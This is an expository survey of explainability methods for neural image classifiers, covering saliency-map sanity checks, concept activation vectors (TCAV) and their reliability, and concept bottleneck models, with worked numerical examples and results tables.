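In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on what a network had learned. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroyed everything the network had learned, so a map that explained that learning should have changed completely.

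Randomising the network's weights changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, but not those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM. Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were in between. Randomisation scrambled which pixels counted for and against the class, but a person could still make out the bird in the photograph. The bird stayed visible because both methods multiply by the input. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of a bright object survives.

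Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of the labels. The maps from Integrated Gradients still showed the shapes of the digits, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for genuine explanations. An edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained network, also produced pictures that looked very similar to some saliency maps.

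The table combines Kindermans and colleagues' results for a constant shift with Adebayo and colleagues' results for random weights. A reliable method should have "yes" in both columns.

| Method | Same map after the shift? | Different map with random weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Yes | Yes |
| Guided Backpropagation | Yes | No |
| Gradient times input | No | Partly |
| Integrated Gradients | Depends on the baseline | Partly |
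| Grad-CAM | Not tested | Yes |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Not tested | No |
| LIME | Not tested | Not tested |

Guided Backpropagation had become popular because its pictures looked better than those from plain gradients, but it failed the test that plain gradients passed. People had been choosing methods partly by how the pictures looked, and a sharp picture of the object looks convincing whether or not the network used the object.

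Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the result depends on the task. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A map for a random network may well highlight it too, so similar maps reveal little about the method.

They designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a map of everything in the picture. One task placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the correct label. Maps from a network trained on this task highlighted the espresso, while maps from a random network highlighted both halves. Guided Backpropagation passed these tests, as did the plain gradient.

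The reply shows that Guided Backpropagation's maps sometimes do depend on the network, so its failures in Adebayo's tests don't justify rejecting it altogether. But the method failed on ordinary photographs with one main object, which is what most people use saliency maps for, so a plausible map of such a photograph is still weak evidence about the network. Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but their results suggest that passing the test is not strong evidence for a method either.

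### The captioned photographs

These tests compared maps with other maps. Kim and colleagues tested whether people could learn something true from the maps, using networks for which the researchers had a good idea of the right answer.

Each training image was a photograph of a zebra, cab or cucumber with a caption at the bottom. In the first version of the training set, every caption was correct, so a network could classify a cab from the picture or from the word "cab". In other versions, random words replaced some or all of the captions, which made the captions less useful for classification. Four networks were trained, each on a version with a different share of random captions.

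The researchers tested each network on photographs without captions to find out whether it had relied on the picture or the caption. A network that still did well had relied on the picture. By this measure, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption for cabs. For cucumbers, the results varied, and networks trained with less reliable captions did better on photographs without captions.

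Kim and colleagues then showed 50 online workers maps from two of the networks, the one whose captions were all correct and the one whose captions were all random. The maps came from two methods, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for many noisy copies of a photograph. Each worker saw maps from only one network and completed six tasks, one for each combination of class and method. In each task, the worker looked at four photographs with their maps, then rated the importance of the picture and of the caption from 1 to 10 and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

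Workers using the maps correctly judged whether the image or the caption was more important 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For cabs, they wrongly thought that the caption mattered more to the network with correct captions. They saw no clear difference for the network with random captions, although those captions had contained no useful information. Whenever one heatmap method gave the right impression, the other did not. Workers were also very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right.

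The study has limits. It tested only two methods, and the workers had no training and saw four photographs per task. Grad-CAM, which did better in the randomisation test, might have done better here. The same researchers were proposing an alternative, concept activation vectors, whose scores closely matched the right answers in this experiment, but they did not ask the workers to interpret those scores. Been Kim was also a co-author of both the shift and the randomisation papers, so these three criticisms are not fully independent. (Ghorbani and colleagues worked separately, at Stanford.)

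### Where, but not what

The captions were always at the bottom of the photograph, so a worker only had to know where the important pixels were, which a good heatmap should have made obvious. The experiment is therefore evidence that these heatmaps were unfaithful or hard to read, and better heatmaps could in principle solve both problems.

A separate complaint is that even a perfectly faithful heatmap doesn't show which feature of the highlighted region the network used. If the map highlights a zebra's side, the network may have used the stripes, the contrast of black and white, the texture of the hair or the curve of the belly, all of which are in the same pixels. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) describes its own saliency method as learning "where" an algorithm "looks", which doesn't identify what the algorithm detects there.

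The inventors of heatmap methods noticed this limit themselves. Selvaraju and colleagues noted that Grad-CAM could find a cat, but that its map did not show why the network had called it a "tiger cat" rather than another kind. Their sharper version showed stripes and pointed ears, but the viewer still had to recognise these features and guess which ones had influenced the network. Ribeiro and colleagues pointed out that if a network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", LIME cannot explain why, because the tone covers the whole picture rather than a particular patch.

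The location of a highlighted area is sometimes enough to identify the concept. In the wolf photographs, the highlighted area contained snow and little else, so the students could identify the concept themselves. Highlights are also easier to interpret in text. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94 per cent accuracy, and found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting". A person could see at once that the highlighted word had nothing to do with religion. Individual pixels have no such meaning, which is also why rule extraction had not carried over to images.

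Kim and colleagues add that each heatmap covers only one photograph. If the ears are brighter in one cat's heatmap than in another's, it is unclear how much ears matter for recognising cats in general. To judge that, someone would have to find the ears in many maps and form an overall impression. Users also cannot ask about a concept they care about, because they only get what the map highlights.

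Only this second complaint is a direct argument for concepts. If the maps are unfaithful, the natural response is to make more faithful ones, and concept-based explanations can be unfaithful too. But even a faithful map can leave open whether the network used stripes or colour, which is a reason to look for "striped" itself.

### What people want from an explanation

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant or why it mattered. He argued that people demand explanations when the goal used in training differs from what they want. He cited a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma. The prediction was accurate because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but using the model to decide who needed care could have deprived them of that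 treatment.

Lipton warned that a saliency map might change a lot if a single pixel moved. He also worried that explanations designed to satisfy people could become plausible but misleading. Later experiments with random weights supported this second concern, although nobody had designed Guided Backpropagation to deceive.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that people need explanations when they cannot write down everything they want from a system. For example, nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car must be safe. A machine that sorts letters by postcode needs no explanation, because its mistakes are minor and its task is well understood.

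Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three ways to test explanations. Researchers can have specialists use the explanations in real work, give ordinary people a simplified task, or measure some property without involving people. The captioned photographs are a test of the second kind, and the random weights are of the third. They also asked what the basic units of an explanation should be, and contrasted raw features, such as individual pixels, with meaningful ones, such as a group of pixels that forms a "chair". They treated this as an open question for experiments.

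In a 2017 review drawing on philosophy and psychology, the computer scientist Tim Miller found that people usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another, and that they expect a few selected causes rather than a complete list. Heatmaps are poorly suited to this. The maps for "tiger cat" and "Persian cat" may cover the same animal, while "because it has stripes" explains the choice between them. This is a good reason to try concepts, but it doesn't show that explanations using them help people make better decisions.

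### What feature attribution is still for

Researchers still use feature attribution. Grad-CAM maps remain common in medical imaging papers, where the locations they highlight can reveal that a classifier is responding to a label in the corner of an X-ray rather than to the lungs. Analysts also use attribution on tables of data, such as loan applications, whose columns already have names. Interpreto, the 2025 library for explaining language models, includes both word attribution and concept-based methods.

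Attribution has also moved inside the network. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published "attribution graphs" for language models, which estimate how much learned features contribute to one another and to the next word. The calculation is closely related to multiplying a gradient by an input, but the inputs are candidate concepts instead of pixels.

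## How did concept activation vectors turn a concept into a test?

If a heatmap highlights a zebra's side, the network may have used the stripes or something else in the same pixels. Kim and colleagues developed Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which tests the role of the stripes directly. Most of the parts it combined already existed.

### Arithmetic with words

In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) trained a network to predict which words appear near a given word in news articles. Training gave each word a vector of several hundred numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts got similar vectors. When the researchers subtracted the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid" and added the vector for "France", the result was closest to the vector for "Paris".

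Suppose a network represented each word with only two numbers, with Spain at (1, 1) and Madrid at (1, 4). The step from the country to its capital is then (0, 3). Adding the same step to France, at (5, 1), gives (5, 4), so Paris should be near there. The network now represents "capital of" as a direction, although nobody labeled which cities were capitals.

The pattern is only approximate. The best vectors of 300 numbers gave the right answer for 61 per cent of a set of such analogies. The search for the nearest word left out the three words in the question, which may have made the task easier. Mikolov and colleagues doubted that these straight-line relations came from their network's unusually simple design, because more complex recurrent networks also got better at the analogies with more training data. That gave some reason to look for directions in other kinds of network.

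### Probes

An ordinary image classifier ends with a weighted sum, so its last hidden layer has to make the classes separable by straight boundaries. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) asked how early in a network this separation becomes possible. At each layer they trained a probe, in this case a linear classifier, to predict an image's class. The probes did not affect the network, and Alain and Bengio compared them to thermometers measuring temperature in many places at once.

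In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the probes' error rate fell at almost every step, from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent in the deepest layer Alain and Bengio listed. Layers cannot add information about a photograph, but they can make that information easier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a picture of a lion and a page of computer code for the same lion. The code contains more information, but a person could recognise the danger in time only from the picture.

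These probes predicted the network's own classes. Alain and Bengio noted that other labels would work too, so a probe could test whether a layer holds information about any factor a researcher cares about. In similar unpublished work, Nicholas Carlini trained linear classifiers on a network's final class scores to recognise concepts that were not among its labels. Kim and colleagues credit this work in their acknowledgements as one of their motivations.

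A successful probe is weak evidence on its own. In a handwritten-digit network whose weights were still random, passing the images through the layers cut the probes' error from 8 to 2 per cent, so a probe can succeed before the network has learned anything. A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. Kim and colleagues' main addition was a way to test whether it does.

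### From pictures to a score

To test whether "striped" matters to a network's "zebra" class, an analyst would:

1. Collect pictures of striped objects and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. This is the concept activation vector, or CAV.
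5. For each zebra photograph, calculate how the zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly along the CAV.
6. Count the share of zebra photographs for which the score would rise.

Suppose the layer has two units, A and B, and the classifier calls a picture striped when 3A + 4B is greater than 10. The vector at right angles to that boundary is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives the CAV, (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

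The formula for the fifth step is:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activation vector for photograph x, v is the CAV, and h is the rest of the network, which turns activations into the zebra score. The gradient, ∇h, shows how strongly each unit affects that score. Multiplying the gradient by the CAV, number by number, and adding the results gives S(x), which measures how sensitive the zebra score is to the concept for that photograph. A saliency map uses the same kind of gradient to measure sensitivity to each pixel instead of to a concept.

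The TCAV score is the share of positive sensitivities:

TCAV = (number of zebra photographs with S(x) > 0) / (number of zebra photographs)

The table applies both formulas to five photographs with invented gradients.

| Photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Would the score rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 0.6 | Yes |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | Yes |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | 0.2 | Yes |
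| 4 | (1, −1) | −0.2 | No |
| 5 | (2, −1) | 0.4 | Yes |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. The score ignores the size of each sensitivity, so it does not mean that stripes account for 80 per cent of the decision. If the gradient for photograph 4 were (10, −10), its sensitivity would be −2 and the five sensitivities would add up to zero. Moving along the CAV would then have no effect on the zebra score on average, but the TCAV score would still be 0.8.

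Kim and colleagues chose the count because it is easy to interpret, and noted that another measure could take size into account. *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) describes one alternative that shifts the activations along the CAV and measures the effect on the prediction.

### Ruling out meaningless directions

A linear classifier will find some direction even if the "concept" pictures are chosen at random. Kim and colleagues therefore trained the CAV many times, typically 500, with a different set of random pictures each time, and used a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differed from 0.5, the value expected if the direction had no consistent effect. Because they tested two hypotheses, they halved the usual significance threshold.

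The test removed at least one misleading result. In one layer, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, but the score was not consistent enough across runs to pass. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture for zebras.

A concept can pass the test without being important. If 500 scores averaged 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average would be more than four standard errors above 0.5, which is statistically significant. Yet moving along the CAV would raise the class score for only 52% of the photographs on average.

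Kim and colleagues also trained relative CAVs, which compare concepts with each other. For "striped", the comparison set can consist of dotted and meshed textures instead of random pictures, so the resulting direction separates stripes from other patterns. Many of their published results use relative CAVs, so a high score often means that a concept mattered more than the alternatives they chose.

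### Stripes, aprons and eye disease

Kim and colleagues first checked whether the CAVs matched their names. They took pictures that hadn't been used to train a CAV and sorted them by how closely their activations lined up with it. When they sorted striped pictures by a CAV for "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, which suggests that the CAV had picked up business clothing. That association is reasonable, but it shows that a CAV can include things its name doesn't mention.

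They then tested two widely used image classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3. "Red" mattered for classifying fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. For dumbbells, the small sets of search-engine pictures were enough to show that "arms" mattered more than the other concepts tested. This agreed with an earlier visualisation in which a network's generated image of a dumbbell included an arm.

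Neither network had labels for gender or race, but both were sensitive to these concepts. The concept "female" was highly relevant to the "apron" class, and the score for ping-pong balls depended on a concept for a particular race, as other researchers had suspected. The race concept had a stronger effect in layers closer to the output, while textures such as stripes had an effect in earlier layers.

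The medical test used a network that graded photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from level 0 (none) to level 4 (most severe). For level 4, TCAV gave high scores to the signs doctors use for that level and a low score to an irrelevant one. For level 1, the results sometimes disagreed with doctors' rules. A type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe level had a fairly high score, and the network often mistook level 1 for level 2. The doctor Kim and colleagues consulted said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight at level 1.

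A heatmap would not easily support this kind of conversation, in which the doctor could object to a concept she already used. But the example doesn't quite explain the errors. A high score at level 1 means that the aneurysms pushed the network towards level 1. To cause the mistake, they would have to raise the network's level 2 output more than its level 1 output, which counting positive sensitivities cannot show. Kim and colleagues did not report changing the model to see whether it made fewer mistakes.

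Other researchers soon used CAVs in their own fields. Yeh and colleagues list studies in which the texture of cell nuclei mattered for detecting tumours in lymph nodes, and the concept "eye" mattered for recognising category 4 tropical cyclones.

### Four goals

Kim and colleagues set four goals for TCAV, and three of them address complaints about heatmaps. "Customization" means the user can test any concept, including one nobody considered during training, whereas a heatmap limits the user to what it highlights. "Global quantification" means one number describes a whole class, so the user doesn't have to compare heatmaps across dozens of pictures. "Accessibility" means the user needs little or no expertise in machine learning. Participants in the captioned-photograph study had struggled to interpret heatmaps, and a score for "striped" at least uses a word they know.

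The remaining goal, "plug-in readiness", means the method works without retraining or changing the network. Heatmaps already had this advantage, and TCAV has it too.

There is less evidence for accessibility than for the other goals, because the original experiments did not ask non-experts to use TCAV scores. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested a related method, which explains a model's output with a weighted list of concepts, on 125 online participants. With eight concepts per explanation, participants predicted the model's output correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they saw example images instead. The gain was small given how much individual results varied. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts, while some methods use hundreds.

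### Whose examples?

A user can define "striped" with any pictures, so two users may define it differently. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained CAVs for 32 concepts in one scene classifier, first with labelled photographs from the ADE20k collection and then with photographs from the Pascal collection. They compared the two CAVs for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

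The average similarity was below 0.1, even though each CAV recognised its concept well in its own collection. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock". Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the collections were too different. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal's photographs but 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's.

Two CAVs at right angles can both raise the zebra score, so CAVs with low similarity may still give similar TCAV scores. But low similarity is a serious problem for anyone who wants to call one of these vectors the network's concept of a rock. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using example pictures similar to those the network was trained on. This probably helps, but it limits users' freedom to define a concept with whatever pictures they have.

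They also found that many concepts were harder for a classifier to learn than the class they were supposed to explain. One explanation for "bathroom" consisted of toilets, showers, bathtubs and other items, all harder to recognise than a bathroom. If a network recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs, it may not be using bathtubs to recognise bathrooms.

### Tampering with the examples

Someone who wanted a particular result could also alter the concept pictures to get it. Brown and Kvinge (2022) showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that small changes to these pictures could make stripes seem unimportant for zebras, or make corgis seem important for honeycombs. Changes designed for one network also worked to some extent on others.

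Ghorbani and colleagues had shown that heatmaps have a similar weakness, but their attack had to alter the photograph being explained. A single tampered set of concept pictures can affect every explanation that depends on it. Brown and Kvinge conclude that safety-critical systems need to secure the interpretation process as well as the model. The risk is greatest when whoever supplies the examples has an interest in the answer, such as a company auditing its own product. It is much smaller for a researcher who collects the pictures and keeps them secure.

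### When concepts come together

TCAV tests what a network would do if its activations moved along a certain direction, but it is less certain that the direction represents the concept it is named after. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that uses only an animal's colour, and data in which 90 per cent of the cats are white and 90 per cent of the dogs are black. The CAV for "cat" may then be close to the one for "white", so TCAV could show that "cat" matters to the model even though the model uses only colour.

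One reply is to change the concept itself and leave everything else alone. The causal concept effect, which Yeh and colleagues describe, is:

effect = E[f(x) | do(c = 1)] − E[f(x) | do(c = 0)]

E means the average, f(x) is the model's output, and "do" means that someone sets the concept c to present (1) or absent (0) instead of observing it. Suppose the model outputs 1 for a white animal and 0 for a black one, and its average output is 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for dogs, a difference of 0.8. Turning every dog into a cat of the same colour would not change any output, so the causal effect of "cat" is zero.

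Such pictures are hard to make because researchers need either an artificial setting where they control every object or a second model that can generate convincing images. In *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) combine an image generator with a causal model of how the concepts affect each other, and try this on classifiers of celebrity faces. They stress that the explanations hold only under the framework's assumptions. Researchers can use this approach to answer a question that they can't answer with TCAV, but it is much more complicated.

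In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied how often a CAV's name misdescribes what it represents. They built an artificial dataset, Elements, in which they could control the colour, shape, texture and position of every object, and which of these properties occurred together. They found that CAVs can mix related concepts and can depend on where a concept appears in the picture. Position can matter because TCAV treats a filter's activation at each position as a separate number, so a classifier trained on pictures with stripes on the left can learn "stripes on the left".

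CAVs for the same concept in different layers affected the network differently, so a result for one layer may not describe the whole model. When Nicolson and colleagues examined a published use of CAVs in skin cancer diagnosis, overlapping concepts made the results impossible to interpret. The choice of comparison pictures also strongly influenced what a CAV meant.

They do not recommend abandoning CAVs, but they advise users to train them in several layers, check whether related concepts overlap as expected, and look for any dependence on position. They also use CAVs to test whether a network's response to a concept depends on where the concept appears. It does if, for example, the network is sensitive to "stripes on the left" but not to "stripes on the right".

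### Regions instead of directions

A CAV also needs a straight cut between the concept and everything else, which the curved regions of Crabbé and van der Schaar do not. To find a region, they start by measuring how close an activation vector is to each example, then calculate:

density = average closeness to examples with the concept − average closeness to examples without it

In the version of the animal classifier with no straight cut, the zebra is at (0, 0), the tiger at (4, 4), the lion at (4, 0) and the cow at (0, 4). A new photograph is at (1, 0). If closeness is e^(−d²/8), where d is the distance between two points, the photograph's closeness is 0.88 to the zebra, 0.04 to the tiger, 0.32 to the lion and 0.12 to the cow. The density for "striped" is the average closeness to the striped animals minus the average closeness to the others, or 0.46 − 0.22 = 0.24. This is positive, so the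 photograph belongs with the striped animals. In practice, Crabbé and van der Schaar train a classifier with a curved boundary to draw the border of this concept activation region, because that is faster with many examples.

Their version of the TCAV score, called TCAR, is the share of a class's examples that fall inside the region. They compared both scores with the share of examples that people had labeled as having the concept. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

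| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV sometimes suggested associations that did not exist, such as yellow wings for American crows. The curved classifiers also recognised concepts more accurately than linear ones, especially in later layers. This is good evidence that networks can represent concepts in a form that a CAV misses. Crabbé and van der Schaar report that their explanations are robust to adversarial changes.

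However, comparing the scores is not entirely fair, because TCAR and TCAV measure different things. TCAR measures whether a concept is present in a class's activations, so it should match the human labels, while TCAV measures whether more of the concept would raise the class score. Every zebra has hooves, so TCAR for "hooves" could be close to 1 even if hooves had no effect on the network's zebra score. When Crabbé and van der Schaar dropped the concept direction, they also lost the test of whether the network uses a concept, which had distinguished TCAV from a probe.

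Their medical example has the same limit. They trained a network to predict deaths from prostate cancer in a dataset of 171,942 men, and could then identify each patient's cancer grade from the activations with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy, although the grade was not among the inputs. They concluded that the network had rediscovered the grading system. But the grade can be calculated from two scores that were among the inputs, so finding it in the activations is only modest evidence that the network had learned to calculate it. They used a linear boundary here, so identifying the grades did not require a curved region.

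### How repeatable are the scores?

A CAV depends on the random pictures in the comparison set, so Kim and colleagues trained it repeatedly. In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under mild conditions, the variance of a CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random pictures. Ten times as many pictures therefore reduce the variance to a tenth. They found the same pattern in experiments with images, tables, text, and models that combine images with text.

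In most of their experiments, though, the variance of the TCAV score stopped falling as N grew, and they warn that an analyst could get 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. This happens because the score counts each photograph as a yes or a no, depending on the sign of its sensitivity. Suppose a photograph has the gradient (−4, 3). With the CAV (0.6, 0.8), its sensitivity is −2.4 + 2.4 = 0. If a new set of random pictures changes the CAV slightly to (0.59, 0.81), the sensitivity is 0.07 and the photograph counts as a yes. With (0.61, 0.79), it is −0.07 and the photograph counts as a no. More pictures make these changes smaller, but even a tiny change determines how a photograph exactly on the border is counted.

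Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend putting as many random pictures as possible into one CAV when people need a stable direction, for example to correct a bias in a model. They also advise calculating the CAV by subtracting the average activations of the random pictures from those of the concept pictures, which is much faster than training a classifier. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend dividing the pictures among several runs and averaging the results, because the variance falls in proportion to the number of runs.

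Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, argue that it is better to change the score. They replace each yes or no with a number between 0 and 1:

α-TCAV = average of Φ(α × S(x))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which gives 0.5 for a sensitivity of zero and approaches 1 for large positive sensitivities and 0 for large negative ones. α sets how steep the curve is. With α = 10, the five photographs in the earlier table score 0.80, the same as their ordinary TCAV score. With α = 1 they score 0.63, because most of the sensitivities are fairly small. If the gradient for photograph 4 changes to (10, −10), the score falls to 0.55, while the ordinary TCAV score stays at 0.80.

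A photograph on the border now contributes about a half whichever way the CAV shifts, so using more random pictures makes the score more stable. Assuming that the sensitivities follow a normal distribution, Schnoor and colleagues show that one CAV trained on all the pictures can match the average of the multi-run score with no more variance. They therefore question dividing the pictures among several CAVs. Wenkmann and Garreau's advice to average several runs applies to the original score, so it does not conflict with this result.

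Both studies matter most for concepts with weak effects, where a different set of random pictures can reverse the conclusion. They concern whether an analyst would get the same answer again, which is easier to establish than whether the answer is right. Wenkmann and Garreau point out that methods are difficult to compare on correctness because a concept's true role in a real network is usually unknown.

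## Why build a network that must name concepts before it answers?

A concept activation vector is labeled with a concept that nobody trained the network to represent, so there is always some doubt about whether the label is right. The alternative is to train a network to predict named concepts and make its answer depend only on those predictions. Computer-vision groups built similar systems in 2009, for reasons that had little to do with explaining decisions.

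### Recognising an animal from its description

An image classifier normally needs labelled photographs of every class it recognises. In *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009) wanted to recognise animals without any training photographs of them. They described each animal by its attributes, nameable properties shared by many classes, such as "striped" or "lives in water".

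*A dataset for Attribute Based Classification* (2009), which the Institute of Science and Technology Austria hosts, has 30,475 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and a table of 85 attribute values for each kind. The table comes from a 1991 cognitive science study. Its values describe each kind of animal as a whole, so nobody had to label the attributes in each photograph.

The more successful of their two methods, direct attribute prediction, trains a classifier for each attribute on photographs of some animals and then applies these classifiers to photographs of others. Each unseen animal gets a score:

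score = Π P(aₘ | photograph) / P(aₘ)

Here aₘ is the table's value for attribute m of that animal. P(aₘ | photograph) is the classifier's probability for that value, and P(aₘ) is how common the value is among the training animals. Π means multiplying the results for all the attributes.

Suppose the classifiers give one photograph probabilities of 0.9 for "black", 0.8 for "white", 0.2 for "striped" and 0.1 for "lives in water". If each attribute is present in half of the training animals, dividing by P(aₘ) doesn't affect the ranking, so this table omits that step.

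| Unseen animal | Black | White | Striped | Lives in water | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant panda | Yes: 0.9 | Yes: 0.8 | No: 0.8 | No: 0.9 | 0.52 |
| Zebra | Yes: 0.9 | Yes: 0.8 | Yes: 0.2 | No: 0.9 | 0.13 |
| Killer whale | Yes: 0.9 | Yes: 0.8 | No: 0.8 | Yes: 0.1 | 0.06 |

The method labels the photograph "giant panda", although no training photograph had that label. According to course slides by Gao (2016), it was right 40.5 per cent of the time on unseen animals, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 65.9 per cent for an ordinary classifier. The other method, which first estimated which familiar animals the photograph resembled and then inferred the attributes from those, scored 27.8 per cent.

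The probabilities for "black" and "striped" also help explain the answer in readable terms, but this was a by-product. Some attributes would have made odd explanations because they were habits, such as what an animal eats, that a photograph seldom shows. A classifier for such an attribute has to rely on something visible that tends to go with it.

The formula also treats attributes as independent, which *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) calls generally incorrect. If a blue background raises the probabilities for both "lives in water" and "has flippers", the method counts the same evidence twice.

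### A wheel detector that detects metal

In *Describing Objects by their Attributes*, Farhadi, Endres and colleagues (2009) made description a main goal. They wanted a system that could call an unfamiliar animal "hairy and four-legged" instead of "unknown", and report anything unusual about a familiar object. But these descriptions of the object did not explain why the system classified it as it did.

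For the 2009 paper "Describing Objects by Their Attributes", researchers paid online workers to label objects from 20 classes with 64 attributes, then tested the system on 12 new classes. Given only a list of attributes for each new class, it recognised 32.5 per cent of the objects. An ordinary classifier needed about eight example photographs per class to do as well.

Farhadi and colleagues also described how a classifier could learn the wrong property, a problem that returned in later systems. The wheels in their training photographs belonged to cars, buses, trains and motorbikes, so a "wheel" classifier could succeed by detecting metal and would then fail on a wooden carriage. In the new photographs, the true correlation between "wheel" and "metallic" was 0.17, but the correlation between the two classifiers' predictions was 0.56.

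They chose visual features that distinguished cars with visible wheels from cars without them, and did the same within every other class. Metal doesn't help distinguish the two groups because both have it. Choosing features this way lowered the correlation to 0.28. Doing so for every attribute raised accuracy on the new classes from 25.2 to 32.5 per cent, so making the names more accurate also improved recognition.

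The list of attributes was also incomplete. Even when given the correct value of every attribute, a simple classifier identified the class only 74 per cent of the time, because a cat and a dog could have exactly the same attributes. Farhadi and colleagues therefore added 1,000 learned distinctions that had no names.

In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (2009), Kumar, Berg and colleagues used named attributes to tell whether two photographs showed the same person despite changes in pose, lighting and expression. Comparing the outputs of 65 classifiers for attributes such as "moustache" and "round jaw" gave the right answer for 83.62 per cent of pairs, better than any earlier method on that test. They thought many clues to identity were hard to put into words, so they also trained classifiers to compare parts of a face with those of particular people, as in "a nose like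 Owen Wilson's". Adding these raised accuracy to 85.29 per cent, compared with 99.20 per cent for people.

### Overtaken by end-to-end networks

The systems of 2009 learned attributes from hand-designed measurements of colour, texture and edges. Deep networks soon learned every step from pixels to answer, which researchers call end-to-end training, and became more accurate. Using named attributes then seemed to mean giving up accuracy for readability.

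Attributes survived mainly where training photographs were scarce. Feris, Lampert and Parikh (2017), in *Visual Attributes*, note that ImageNet had photographs for 30 categories of mushroom, while more than 10,000 species exist. They also describe how attributes can help police search for a suspect from a witness's description and help shoppers find clothes. Explaining a machine's decisions is one of many uses they list.

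Even for unseen classes, predicting attributes one at a time fell behind other methods. *Zero-Shot Learning* (2017) included direct attribute prediction in its comparison for historical reasons. On a replacement dataset with the same 50 animals, ISTA (2017) lists direct attribute prediction at 46.1 per cent accuracy and the method from *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* at 62.5 per cent. The more accurate method still used human descriptions, but it learned to match a photograph with a whole list of attributes at once, so it made no separate decision about each attribute that someone could check.

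### Two stages with concepts in between

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, brought the older design back and combined it with deep networks. They wanted a radiologist to be able to ask whether a model would still predict severe arthritis if it had not detected a bone spur. The model has two stages:

answer = f(g(x))

The first stage, g, turns the image x into a score for each named concept, and the second stage, f, calculates the answer from those scores alone. To build such a model from an ordinary network, an engineer resizes one layer to have one unit per concept and trains each unit to match its concept's label. Only the training images need concept labels.

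Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the stages. In independent training, g learns to predict concepts from images while f learns to predict answers from the correct concept labels. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's imperfect predictions. In joint training, both learn together by reducing a combined error:

total error = answer error + λ × concept error

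A large λ keeps the units close to their labels, and a small one allows them to drift if that improves the answers.

The first task was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second was to identify 200 species in 11,788 photographs of birds, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The knee column in the table gives the root mean square error, a measure of the typical error in grades.

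| Training | Knee grading error | Birds misidentified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9 |
| Ordinary network without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5 |

Predicting concepts first did not reduce accuracy on the knee task. The sequential model matched the ordinary network while using about a quarter of the training data. On the bird task, the bottleneck models made more errors than the ordinary network, although joint training removed most of the difference. The knee task suits this design unusually well because radiologists use the same concepts to determine the grade.

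The bottleneck models also predicted concepts more accurately than probes reading them from an ordinary network. The probes got 9 per cent of bird attributes wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck models. This is a reason to train on the concepts when people already know which ones they care about.

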